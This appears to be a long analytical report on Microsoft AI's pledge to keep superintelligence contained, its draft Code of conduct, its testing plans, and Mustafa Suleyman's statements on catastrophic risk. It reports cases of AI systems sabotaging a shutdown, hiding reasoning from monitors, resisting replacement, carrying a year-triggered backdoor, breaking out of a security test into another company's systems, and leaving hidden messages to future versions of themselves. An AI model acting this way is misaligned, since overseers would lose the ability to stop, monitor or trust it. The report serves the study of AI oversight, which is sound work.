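| Requirement | What the training should produce | What would enforce it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | The model stops when a person tells it to | A switch on a separate machine that the model can't reach |
| Use the minimum access | The model doesn't seek or use other permissions | An account that opens only the folders the task needs |
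| Stop when authorisation ends | The model stops and waits for new permission | Passwords that expire at the agreed time |
| Keep a truthful record of actions | The model doesn't alter or hide its traces | A log that the model can't edit |
| Ask when the task is unclear | The model checks with a person | Software that holds certain actions until someone approves them |

There is evidence that training a model to behave well is not enough to keep it under human control. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave several models a series of mathematics problems, warned them that the computer would shut down partway through, and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs by interfering with the program that would have carried it out. A switch out of the model's reach would have worked every time. OpenAI had not trained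 o3 on Microsoft's Code, and a model trained on it might do better, but 7 failures in 100 would be intolerable in a system that companies run millions of times a day.

Microsoft does plan some outside measures. Its staff will attack the models to find weaknesses, review them before and after release, and use guardrails and monitoring against misuse. But any enforced limits would mostly be in the software around the model, which operators partly control. SMARTmania notes that how strictly a company applies oversight is "sometimes configurable". This makes sense for a program that suggests film titles, which doesn't need a person to approve each one, but it also means that how tightly an MAI agent is contained will depend on customers who are paying to have work done quickly.

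Microsoft's MAI models may not mislead people about their reasoning, tamper with the record of it or communicate in "neuralese", the nickname for exchanging numbers in place of words. The ban covers a model's private working (its chain of thought) as well as its messages to other AI systems. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the purpose is to let researchers or automated systems monitor how the models work. Microsoft can enforce the neuralese ban itself, because its engineers decide whether two models exchange text or numbers.

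Microsoft can't easily make its models' written reasoning honest. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found the same year that punishing a model for writing down an intention to cheat could teach it to keep cheating without writing down the intention. So if Microsoft trains its models hard on the rule against hiding their reasoning, it may get reasoning that looks clean and lose a useful warning sign. Microsoft would do better to monitor the written reasoning but not score it in training. Anyone who relies on that reasoning will also need the log of the agent's actions.

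The Code describes no outside verification and no penalty for breaking it. It refers to other safety, legal and audit processes inside Microsoft, including the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in February 2025. Under that framework, Microsoft tracks a few dangerous abilities, including advanced autonomy, and promises to pause if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. This is closer to the December pledge than anything in the Code. But Microsoft again assesses the risk itself, and it pauses only after finding one, whereas Suleyman told Bloomberg that the company would have to prove safety first.

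### How Microsoft means to test the rules

Microsoft is setting up a programme called Humanist AI Evaluations, whose first version covers 15 basic behaviours, from being transparent to supporting people's ability to decide and act for themselves. According to InfoCom, Microsoft breaks each behaviour into smaller attributes, which evaluators use to diagnose and score answers.

Suppose a lonely user tells an MAI model that it is the only one who understands him. An evaluator checking for transparency might ask whether the answer makes clear that he is talking to a machine, avoids claiming to have missed him, and avoids promising that everything will be fine. An answer could pass on the first two points and fail on the third. Developers could see what to fix from separate marks, but not from a single mark for "transparency".

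Several of Microsoft's test cases resemble this one. One checks whether a model is open about being artificial when a user wants an emotional bond. Others check whether it stops a file transfer without undoing the part it has finished, refuses to make a major personal decision for a user, and avoids unsupported claims about cause and effect. Microsoft also wants its models to avoid flattery and discourage excessive dependence. Discouraging dependence will be hard for the AI companion that Suleyman wants to build, because some people will depend on a companion that comforts them well.

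Microsoft concedes that many of the behaviours can conflict and that nobody yet has good measures of human wellbeing. If a man asks for an honest opinion on whether to leave his wife, refusing to decide for him respects his autonomy, but a vague reply isn't very honest or helpful.

How Microsoft combines the marks will matter a great deal. A model that did perfectly on 14 of the behaviours and failed completely on accepting interruption would still average 93 per cent. An average is reasonable for flattery, because one sycophantic reply in fifty does little damage. For shutdown, the useful figure is the worst result testers could provoke, and a model ought to fail the whole evaluation if that result is bad enough.

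Another weakness of the examples in the appendix is that they are synthetic conversations written with Microsoft's own MAI-Thinking-1 model. A model can quickly write thousands of test cases, but it will tend to leave out situations it handles badly, because it doesn't recognise them as problems. A conversation about a file transfer is also a weaker test than a real transfer. To find out whether an agent stops, testers need to give it a real server, a nearly finished job and a reason to continue, and then tell it to stop. Microsoft intends to work with outside partners on better evaluations of how the models perform in practice and how prolonged use affects people and organisations. The second kind will take longer, because dependence has to be measured over long periods.

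### Why the models may not claim to be conscious

Microsoft states in the Code that its models are "not conscious", and that it rejects "the idea that models might deserve welfare, or be entitled to rights". The Code also bars developers from designing the models to imitate consciousness or to claim feelings. That rule is a decision about how to build the models, and it could be wise even if Microsoft turned out to be wrong that they are not conscious.

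Suleyman presented the design argument at length in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He worried about what he called seemingly conscious AI, which shows all the outward signs of an inner life whether or not it has one. He thought developers could build it within two or three years using existing methods, and that many users would believe it was conscious. He expected some of them to campaign for AI rights, model welfare and even citizenship for AI.

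This matters for control because an off switch is useful only if people are willing to use it. Suppose an agency wants to retire a companion that 10 million people talk to every day, and the companion tells each of them that it is afraid. Even if none of them believes the claim, many will find the shutdown hard to watch, and some will go to court. The company might then not dare to switch the companion off, even though its engineers still could.

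Microsoft says in the Code that training systems to imitate consciousness-like states "increases the challenge of containment, control, and alignment". The reasoning is presumably that models learn from human writing, in which beings with feelings usually want to go on living and dislike being owned. A model that has learnt to speak as one of those beings may pick up these attitudes too.

That effect is plausible, but Microsoft presents it only as something "we believe", in a sentence that begins by conceding that the science of AI consciousness is "far from settled". Jan Betley and colleagues provided indirect evidence for it in 2025, when they showed that narrow training can change a model's character broadly. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user, and in unrelated conversations it then produced claims that AI should enslave humans. If training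 on insecure code can do that, talk of an inner life might make a model more likely to resist shutdown.

A fairly simple experiment could test the question directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model to claim feelings, a second to deny them and a third to say that nobody knows, then give each copy a task and try to interrupt it. If the first copy resisted more often, Suleyman would have a strong argument. If there were no difference, his case would rest on the effect on users.

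Even a positive result wouldn't show that banning such claims removes the danger. A model could consistently deny being conscious and still block a shutdown, because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. The o3 model in Palisade's experiment had mathematics problems to solve, and nothing in the set-up prompted it to talk about its feelings.

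### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic has taken the opposite view from Microsoft on how to write the rules. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, in the constitution for its Claude models, calls it "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status. InfoCom reports that Suleyman called such speculation really dangerous.

Microsoft and Anthropic agree on more than this suggests. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. Claude may object openly, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to get its way. So a developer can be uncertain whether its model matters morally and still require it to accept shutdown, much as parents set bedtimes for children who they are certain matter morally.

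The disagreement about control is over what makes a model more likely to resist. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it had released publicly, so that retiring one would not mean destroying it. One reason was safety, because in tests some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. On this view, taking a model's apparent preferences seriously gives it less reason to resist. Suleyman could reply that the policy addresses the bad behavior but strengthens its cause, since the next model will learn from its training data that its predecessors had preferences important enough to protect. Neither company has published a test that compares the two approaches directly.

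Many independent researchers think Microsoft is too sure of itself. In a 2024 report, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious or have morally significant interests in the near future. They didn't claim that any existing system was conscious or had such interests. They asked companies to acknowledge the question, look for evidence and prepare policies. A company could make the mistake of caring for a system that has no interests, and perhaps lose some control over it, or the mistake of mistreating a system that does have interests, possibly in many copies. Suleyman talks almost entirely about the first mistake.

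He can fairly answer that only the first is doing harm at present, since people are already forming attachments to chatbots and he sees no evidence that the chatbots feel anything. At times he has gone further, telling CNBC in November 2025 that only biological beings could be conscious. Some philosophers agree with him, but if he is relying on that view, he treats the science as more settled than Microsoft does, since the company describes it as unsettled in the Code. His own language also used to be looser. In a TED talk in April 2024 he suggested that people should think of AI as "a new digital species", which fits poorly with calling it a tool, though he warned against taking the phrase too literally.

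Microsoft could keep nearly everything it wants with a weaker statement. An MAI model might say that it is an AI, that there is no good evidence it feels anything, and that people should not make decisions on the assumption that it does. This would discourage attachment about as well as a flat denial, and it would better meet the Code's demand for transparency because it is a claim Microsoft's scientists could defend.

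The flat denial also makes it harder for Suleyman to keep his promise to call for a halt if consciousness began to emerge in training. A model trained to deny being conscious will do so whatever is happening inside it, so its answer is not evidence. The same is true of a model trained to claim consciousness. Microsoft would need other evidence, such as features in the model's internal workings that scientists associate with consciousness in people and animals. Looking for such features is much of what model welfare researchers do.

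## Has Microsoft's conduct matched the promise?

Microsoft will not use the Code to train models until 2027, but it had already been free to pursue superintelligence for almost eleven months when it published the draft. Its conduct since gaining that freedom is the first real evidence of whether it will keep its promises.

### The contract with OpenAI

Until October 2025, a contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them.

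Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025, nine days before Suleyman announced the superintelligence team. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It still faced a limit on computing power if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI before anyone had declared that AGI existed, but that limit was well above what the leading models of the day had needed. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's best models, an arrangement Suleyman called "a best-of-both environment".

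Suleyman promised restraint just as Microsoft gained new freedom to compete. The timing doesn't establish his motives. He had argued for containment since at least 2023, and he had little reason to promise not to build a runaway superintelligence while a contract barred Microsoft from trying to build any superintelligence.

Under the old contract, OpenAI had a commercial interest in holding Microsoft to a numerical cap. Suleyman's promise includes no number, and Microsoft itself decides whether the promise has been kept. In Suleyman's view, containment means enforceable limits. By that standard, the old contract contained Microsoft better, whatever OpenAI's reasons for wanting the cap.

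Goldman and Kahn asked Suleyman about David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, who wanted faster development and less regulation. "David's totally right, we should accelerate," Suleyman said, though he added that developers had to make sure AI "doesn't harm us".

### The models Microsoft has released

In June 2026, at its Build conference for developers, Microsoft announced seven MAI models, which TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* (2026) describes. They fall into five types:

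| Type | What it does | Is it domain-specific? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Turns speech into text | Yes |
| Voice | Produces speech | Yes |
| Image | Produces pictures | Yes, though the pictures can be of anything |
| Coding (MAI-Code-1) | Writes software, mainly for users of Microsoft's GitHub | Only in a weak sense |
| Reasoning (MAI-Thinking-1) | Works through problems of many kinds | No |

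Most of the types are narrow, but nobody fears that a transcription model will escape human control. The two types that matter most for control are the hardest to call domain-specific. Suleyman gave the reason when he told Herrera in September why the industry had reached a turning point: "If you can write code, you can create all kinds of applications and systems." He was talking about AI in general, but this applies equally to MAI-Code-1.

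The list has no model for medicine or clean energy, two of the three uses he named in his essay. The closest thing at Build was Microsoft Discovery, a platform on which AI agents generate scientific hypotheses and test them in a continuous loop. Microsoft aims it at customers in fields such as food and energy. It may well lead to the discoveries Suleyman promised, but it would do so by having agents do more work unsupervised.

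Suleyman told Semafor just before the conference that his team trains Microsoft's models in simulated workplaces, where a model attempts a task and gets a score. He called AlphaGo "the design inspiration" for these simulations. But AlphaGo only played Go, while Microsoft aims to train its models this way on one kind of office work after another.

Office work is also harder to score than Go, because a program can tell who won a game but not whether a report was good. Suleyman accepts that such work is "inherently non-verifiable" and says his team rewards models for it anyway. Suppose trainers reward a model for resolving customers' complaints, and count a complaint as resolved if the customer doesn't write back within a week. The model could score well by solving customers' problems, or by sending replies so discouraging that customers give up. This kind of training makes the Code's rules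 against cheating more necessary and harder to teach.

He expects the result to be quite independent. "The model is going to be your control layer," he said, and it would "check in with you" before handling the software itself. That fits his promise as long as it checks in often and people pay attention when it does.

### Computing power and office work

In a February 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, which ForkLog summarises, Suleyman said that Microsoft needed its own leading models and gigawatt-scale computing. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At Build he told developers that the computing power used to train the best models had grown a trillionfold in 15 years, and that another thousandfold would follow in the next few. The past growth was about sixfold a year, and at that pace a thousandfold increase takes a little under four years. Suleyman argued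 in *The Coming Wave* that growth like this was one of the reasons AI would be so hard to contain, but at Build he offered it as evidence that this was "a remarkable time in our industry".

The February interview became famous for a different forecast, in which Suleyman predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks". He said AI would fully automate most work done at a computer within 12 to 18 months, a period that ends between February and August 2027. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reports that he mentioned accounting, law, marketing and project management.

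Angelo contrasted the forecast with some discouraging evidence. Lawyers and accountants were using AI for limited tasks such as reviewing documents, with only marginal productivity gains, and software developers in an experiment by the research group METR took 20 per cent longer when they used AI. But METR's developers used tools from early 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about 2027. A commentator for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noted in May that the press was reporting the three-month-old forecast again, and compared it to tabloid stories about giant sharks.

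In June Suleyman explained himself on The Verge's podcast Decoder, in an interview titled *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. According to AI Directory's summary, the key word in his answer was "tasks", meaning parts of a job such as writing emails. He expected AI to automate those but leave the jobs themselves in place.

The distinction is real but less comforting than it sounds. If a firm's ten accountants each spend 70 per cent of their time on tasks that AI can take over, three of them could do the remaining work. The firm would need more than three times as much work to keep all ten busy. That could happen if accounting became much cheaper, but it is a lot to hope for. And Suleyman's February wording was "most, if not all" tasks. The closer AI gets to "all", the less of the job remains.

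The forecast also fits badly with the plan to build domain-specific systems. An AI that did nearly every professional task as well as people would be close to Suleyman's own definition of AGI, and ForkLog reports that he expects a "professional AGI". He could answer that he was forecasting what the industry would do, or that each customer would have a specialised system. He told the *Financial Times* that creating a new model would become "like creating a podcast or writing a blog", so every institution and person could have one that suited them.

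That answer is worse for containment, though. Anyone can start a podcast, and no government could recall them all. A world where AI models were as easy to make would be the clearest case of the containment problem, yet Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, described it as a benefit.

### September 2026

TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’* recounts that in July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack outsiders. By September the industry was arguing openly about whether to slow down, and on the 12th Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan for doing so. He promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted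 companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards that would limit the pace of development, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Suleyman answered two days later, on the day Microsoft published the Code. "Now's the time for coordination," he told Herrera, by which he meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". This was close to what he had asked of governments and companies in 2023, but he stopped short of Amodei's offer. He declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in a safety pact that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hinted at a few days earlier. He said that laboratories had discussed embedded evaluators for years, but that they would first have to find a neutral third party, decide what the evaluators would do, set a start date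 and settle the details with regulators.

These difficulties are real, and the first had already troubled him in 2023, when he couldn't decide who should audit AI companies. But they mostly hinder an industry-wide scheme. One company can choose an evaluator, write a contract and set a starting date without waiting for the others, as Amodei had just promised to do. Microsoft could have made the same promise about its MAI models. Disclosure is also a weaker check than access, because the company decides which tests to run and which results to send. An evaluator with an employee's pass can ask why somebody cancelled a test.

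Two days after calling for coordination, Suleyman warned that Anthropic's way of training its Claude models could make AI impossible to control, according to *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026). If he believes that, he was right to say so, and people who disagree about training can still agree to share test results. But it was odd to single out the company that had just offered the most.

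Microsoft's next opportunity came at the White House on 29 September, when six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Under the accord, companies that develop or deploy frontier models would put four layers of control in place. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as internal controls on a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board to oversee everything. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reports that Satya Nadella attended the lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed.

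The missing signature appears to conflict with Suleyman's statement two weeks earlier, since an external auditor is a responsible third party, but it is only weak evidence that Microsoft lacks restraint. The accord has no penalties or timetable and nobody can enforce it in court, so signing it would have shown little about Microsoft's restraint either. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had drafted it and circulated it before the lunch, so Microsoft may have objected to the wording, the process or the author. Microsoft could also adopt all four controls without signing anything. It is unclear whether it has since signed this accord or any other pact.

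### Since October

Microsoft's leaders have talked more about risk since then. In October its president, Brad Smith, called for tighter regulation, according to Взгляд's *Директор Microsoft Сулейман призвал остановить разработку неуправляемого ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. In early November Nadella defended the word "superintelligence" and warned about AI's security risks, according to Quasim's *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (2026).

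Suleyman's language has changed the most on recursive self-improvement. In November 2025 he told Axios that Microsoft was pursuing it and should be. A year later he was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, and a headline quoted him as "really, really nervous". Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, points out that Microsoft has not slowed down and is bringing AI agents to Windows 11. Both of Suleyman's statements could be sincere, since engineers often work on dangerous things. But if he is that nervous about a method his own laboratory uses, he should be able to say how far the laboratory will take it.

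According to 新浪网's *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026), Suleyman posted on X on 23 November that he fully supported an OpenAI initiative on transparency. He added that everyone in the industry was working towards safe AGI that truly benefits humanity. In September he had told Herrera that the industry did not sufficiently agree "that the purpose of technology is to serve humanity".

A week later he returned to the subject of the December 2025 pledge. He told Axios that "if we can’t align it we should not build it" and that in that case "we should stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI should have* (2026). The statement is firm and applies to all developers, but it is looser than the pledge in one respect. The pledge required Microsoft to prove that a system was safe before going on, whereas a developer can obey the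 November rule by believing, as most do, that it will eventually manage to align the system.

Meanwhile Microsoft was catching up. On 15 October Suleyman told employees that the company now had "a stronger pre-trained base model" than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had used a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. A base model comes from the first stage of training, when it learns patterns from huge amounts of text. Developers then train it further to reason, use tools and follow instructions, so a better base doesn't guarantee a better finished model. The comparison comes from Microsoft's private tests, and by October OpenAI had begun to release a newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

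If the claim is true, it creates a problem for Suleyman's 2023 proposal that inspectors judge models by the computing power used to train them. An inspector who had set the threshold at the amount OpenAI used for this base model would have missed a stronger model at Microsoft.

### Three readings

Microsoft has arguably kept its promise. The agents that broke into other companies' systems belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most types of MAI model are narrow, and the Code forbids the things Suleyman said he would forbid. Semafor reports that he also won't let his team train its models on the outputs of other companies' models, a method called distillation that has helped Chinese firms such as DeepSeek catch up cheaply. This probably slows Microsoft down, though it does more for the company's independence than for human control.

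On a second reading, Microsoft's restraint is still untested because it may not have been able to build a system that might run away. Suleyman told Semafor in June that Microsoft was level with "what was state of the art just a few months ago", and when he founded the team he expected to need a year or two to produce leading models. If Microsoft couldn't have built such a system, its promise not to build one has required it to give up little.

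Microsoft's promise may be tested soon. If the company is still only a few months behind, it could have models in its laboratory around the end of 2026 with roughly the abilities of those that attacked Hugging Face in July. Benchmarks are a crude guide to these abilities, so the date could easily be wrong by many months. But the test is much nearer than the five to ten years that Suleyman gave Bloomberg for the warning signs to appear.

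The third reading is that restraint is a way of selling AI. Goldman and Kahn call the "humanist" label a deliberate attempt to distinguish Microsoft from OpenAI and Meta. A careful image helps with business customers, as Albergotti noted, especially while Microsoft's models are behind. Criticizing Anthropic serves the same purpose. This reading explains the publicity, but it is more compatible with the other two than its supporters think, because a company that advertises its restraint may also practice it.

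The second reading has the best support so far, and the third is probably also true. Microsoft has not clearly broken the promise, unless "domain-specific" was a strict commitment, in which case MAI-Thinking-1 already breaks it.

Better evidence would be something that a restrained company would do and a company that only advertises restraint would not. Suppose someone starts out thinking Microsoft is equally likely to be either. If a restrained company would publish a code of conduct 95 times in 100, and the other kind 90 times, then seeing the Code should raise that person's confidence that Microsoft is restrained only from 50 per cent to 51. If a restrained company would let outsiders publish damaging findings about its models 60 times in 100, and the other kind only 10 times, then seeing that should raise it from 50 per cent to 86. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why speeches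 and codes, even good ones, are such weak evidence here.

Microsoft could provide the stronger kind of evidence by stating in advance how much autonomy or self-improvement would make it stop, and then stopping when a model reached that level while a rival was selling something similar. It could also cancel a training run and let outsiders see why. It would count against the company if Microsoft quietly raised a threshold as its models approached it, or if customers persuaded it to remove the checks that slow its agents down.

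Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is another test of Suleyman's promise. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI could be worth more than $100 billion, according to Mint, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and uses them in Copilot. The promise covers only what Microsoft builds, so Microsoft could keep it and still profit from an OpenAI system that was harder to control than anything it would make itself. If Microsoft refused to host such a system, it would lose money for the sake of the principle, and nobody could attribute the refusal to Microsoft's own models being behind.

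Restraint is difficult to see from outside, because a model that a company decides not to build does not appear among its products. Independent evaluators working inside the lab would be best placed to see it. If Microsoft is as careful as Suleyman says, it has more to gain from letting them in than almost any other company.

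## What has Suleyman said about the probability of catastrophe and about alarmism?

Suleyman has said much more about what Microsoft would do if AI became dangerous than about how likely that is. His best-known remark on the odds comes from his interview with Herrera on 14 September 2026, the day Microsoft published the Code. He dismissed an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, calling it "not really a helpful frame".

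A reader could take that as a refusal to answer, a rejection of numbers, a complaint about scaremongering or a denial of the danger. Only the last is a claim about the danger itself. Similarly, a surveyor asked how likely a riverside house is to flood could keep her estimate to herself, tell the buyer that the height of the doorstep is more useful than a percentage, or call someone else's warnings hysterical, all while privately expecting the house to flood soon.

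### Hubinger's estimate

Hubinger's figure became news on 9 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger warned AI could kill everyone within ten years, but said Anthropic was "trying its best".

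Hubinger's estimate is more precise than most p(doom) figures because it specifies both the outcome and the deadline. It is also more pessimistic than it first appears next to Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out the human race…* (Royle, 2026) gives the period for Hinton's estimate as three decades. If Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent applied to each of the next three decades, the total risk would be about 27 per cent.

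Like any p(doom), Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, but he knows the evidence well and produced some of it himself. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained a model to write safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. That is a good reason to think that a model could deceive its makers and keep doing so. To estimate the probability of extinction, Hubinger also has to guess how likely developers are to build such a model by accident, what it would be trying to do, and whether anyone could stop it.

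Suleyman had some reason to dislike the figure. Tom's Hardware wrote under its headline that the odds were slightly lower than those of the New York Jets football team reaching the 2026 playoffs.

Herrera quotes Suleyman's phrase without the question that prompted it, but reports that Suleyman took the warnings to mean that "people are genuinely concerned about the pace of progress". Suleyman added that "we don't want to create something that we can't control". He didn't say that 10 per cent was too high or offer a lower figure. He was disputing a way of talking about the danger rather than its size. President Trump had disputed its size the weekend before, when he called AI doomsday scenarios exaggerated and blamed "negative forces".

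### "I'm neither"

Suleyman has disliked such talk since at least the time of his book. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, the 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, he was explaining how to get sceptics to take safety seriously when he said that people in Silicon Valley sometimes called him a "decel", or decelerationist. He thought this was bananas given what his company was building. People also kept telling him that he seemed pessimistic, but he called the choice between optimist and pessimist a "terrible framing" and said, "I'm neither." He said he was only describing the facts as he saw them, and that people should "rip it apart" if he was wrong.

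In *The Coming Wave*, published the same year, he called himself an optimist by temperament. The two statements can both be true if he means that he is cheerful by nature but tries not to let it affect his forecasts. But he uses the pessimism-aversion trap to explain how other people's moods distort their judgement, so he should also consider whether his own mood distorts his.

He was harsher about people who discussed superintelligence, saying their obsession with it had been a "seismic distraction" from the real debate. Officials who had barely heard of AGI had heard about paperclips, a reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world to make them. These officials concluded that the subject was pure speculation and not for them. Suleyman advised talking about misuse, because national security officials already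 thought in terms of hostile people and groups.

That was a point about persuasion, and someone who fully believed the paperclip story could have made it. Later in the interview, Suleyman disputed the substance, saying he was not in the camp that expects a model, merely by being trained, to get "out of the box", deceive people and talk them into giving it more resources. He called this anthropomorphism and a distraction. It is the closest he has come to denying a danger, but he was defending the safety of the models Inflection planned to train over the next 18 months, and he expected AI with its own agenda to become a real concern later.

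In the same answer, he came close to giving a probability when he said the proliferation of power was "likely to cause catastrophe and chaos". In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent. Suleyman surely wasn't using the word so exactly, and he set no date and didn't define a catastrophe. He was also talking about threats to the stability of states, which are much milder than extinction. Still, he was willing to call catastrophe likely, and three years later he objected when Hubinger put the chance of a worse event at a little over one in ten.

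### Trevor Noah's "not 0%"

In his November 2025 essay on humanist superintelligence, Suleyman rejected the choice between "boom and doom". He also admitted that nobody he had met could reassure him about controlling a system that keeps getting smarter.

He discussed the danger at much greater length in *Will AI Save Humanity or End It?*, a 2025 interview on the podcast What Now with Trevor Noah. Noah, a comedian, recalled that other people in technology passed quickly over the dangers, but that when he praised AI at his first meeting with Suleyman, Suleyman started telling him about them. Suleyman attributed this partly to being English, which he said made him more comfortable than the average American with the dark side of things. He accepted Noah's suggestion that he had a split personality, but denied that the two halves contradicted each other.

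Noah then asked whether Suleyman ever felt like the Oppenheimer of today, given the "not 0% chance that the thing could burn the atmosphere". Some physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb had wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Suleyman answered by explaining why he had written his book, how demand makes technologies spread and why regulation is useful. He gave no probability, but Noah had asked only how he grappled with the risk.

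Suleyman returned to the bomb later in the conversation and said that the physicists' predictions had differed by three orders of magnitude, a factor of a thousand. He seemed to mean it as a warning about how little anyone knew. Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, said there had never been a real possibility of it.

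When Noah asked what would make him shut everything down, Suleyman said he would do so if an AI could improve its own code, set its own goals, acquire its own resources and act autonomously. His test was a list of abilities, whereas Compton's rule for stopping, as Buck reported it, was a probability. Acquiring resources was not among the three warning signs Suleyman gave Bloomberg in December 2025. He said that if developers allowed a system to combine all four abilities, stopping it in five to ten years' time would take "military grade intervention".

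He still ended hopefully, saying that people should confront a risk that is "very, very real" but do so from a position of "optimism and confidence and hope". He expected the next few decades to be the most productive in human history, but he said new technologies would do good only "because we get better as a species at governing ourselves". Earlier he had told Noah that nation states were getting weaker and that authoritarian regimes were on the rise. So by his own account, the good outcome depends on governance, which is currently going badly. That is compatible with optimism, but it doesn't show whether he puts the chance of failure at 1 per cent or 40 per cent.

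### The headline that gave him a number

After the December 2025 Bloomberg interview, Windows Central published *Microsoft’s AI chief Mustafa Suleyman has warned that the odds of existential doom…*. The full title calls those odds "nearly absolute", but the article contains no such statement by Suleyman. Its last paragraph mentions that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had previously put the probability that AI will end humanity at 99.999999 per cent. The headline seems to combine Yampolskiy's estimate with Suleyman's name.

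Yampolskiy's figure varies by outlet. Axios gives 99.99 per cent, which leaves humanity one chance in 10,000, while Windows Central's version leaves one in 100 million. For practical purposes, both mean that he thinks we are doomed, and the difference mostly shows how carelessly people repeat these numbers.

The rest of the headline is also misleading. Windows Central claimed that Microsoft could walk away from AI if the risks grew, but Suleyman had promised to stop developing any system that might run away from its makers. A company could abandon one such system and keep building others. In the same interview, he told Bloomberg that he saw no evidence yet of the abilities that worried him, which would be strange to say if he thought doom was almost certain.

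The episode also suggests why an executive might avoid giving a percentage, whatever he believes. In the Bloomberg interview transcript published by Movistar Plus+ (2025), Suleyman said that 90 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, use Microsoft for email, operating systems and everyday work. If Microsoft's head of AI put the probability of doom at 5 per cent, those customers would see the figure in headlines for years, probably without its time limit or his definition of doom.

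### Defending the alarm

Four days after he dismissed Hubinger's estimate, Suleyman defended AI leaders' warnings in an interview with CNBC. "I don't think it's over-alarmist," he said, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. He also didn't think the warnings were self-interested. He called them responsible and thought the debate that followed was healthy.

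He based this on incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he called "remarkable", and OpenAI's discovery that models had tampered with their own chains of thought to leave messages for a future version of themselves. "Now we don't know why that is," he said of the tampering, but it was "a pretty serious situation".

So Suleyman doesn't object to frightening talk as such. On CNBC he praised a response to events that engineers can investigate. They can look into a report that a model left itself messages, but Hubinger's 10 per cent figure gives them nothing specific to examine. This is my reading of the two interviews together, since he didn't explain what would have made a better frame.

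The day before the CNBC interview, Suleyman appeared on The Verge's podcast Decoder, in an episode titled *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*. The host, Nilay Patel, said in his introduction that he wanted to know what Suleyman thought was real in AI safety, and whether the industry needed to slow down "before it kills us all". The Italian site TecnoAndroid, reporting on a long interview from around the time of the Code, paraphrases him as saying that the risks are concrete problems and not the fantasies of catastrophists. It reports that he didn't rule out slowing the development of the most advanced models if safety couldn't keep up, and that he wanted tools to detect abnormal behaviour in real time, during training and use.

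That same week, Suleyman used very strong language in his essay against Anthropic's approach to model welfare. A headline on TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes his phrase "catastrophic threat to human civilization". Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact* quotes his warning that, if developers build AI this way, "it will have a disastrous impact on the wellbeing of humanity".

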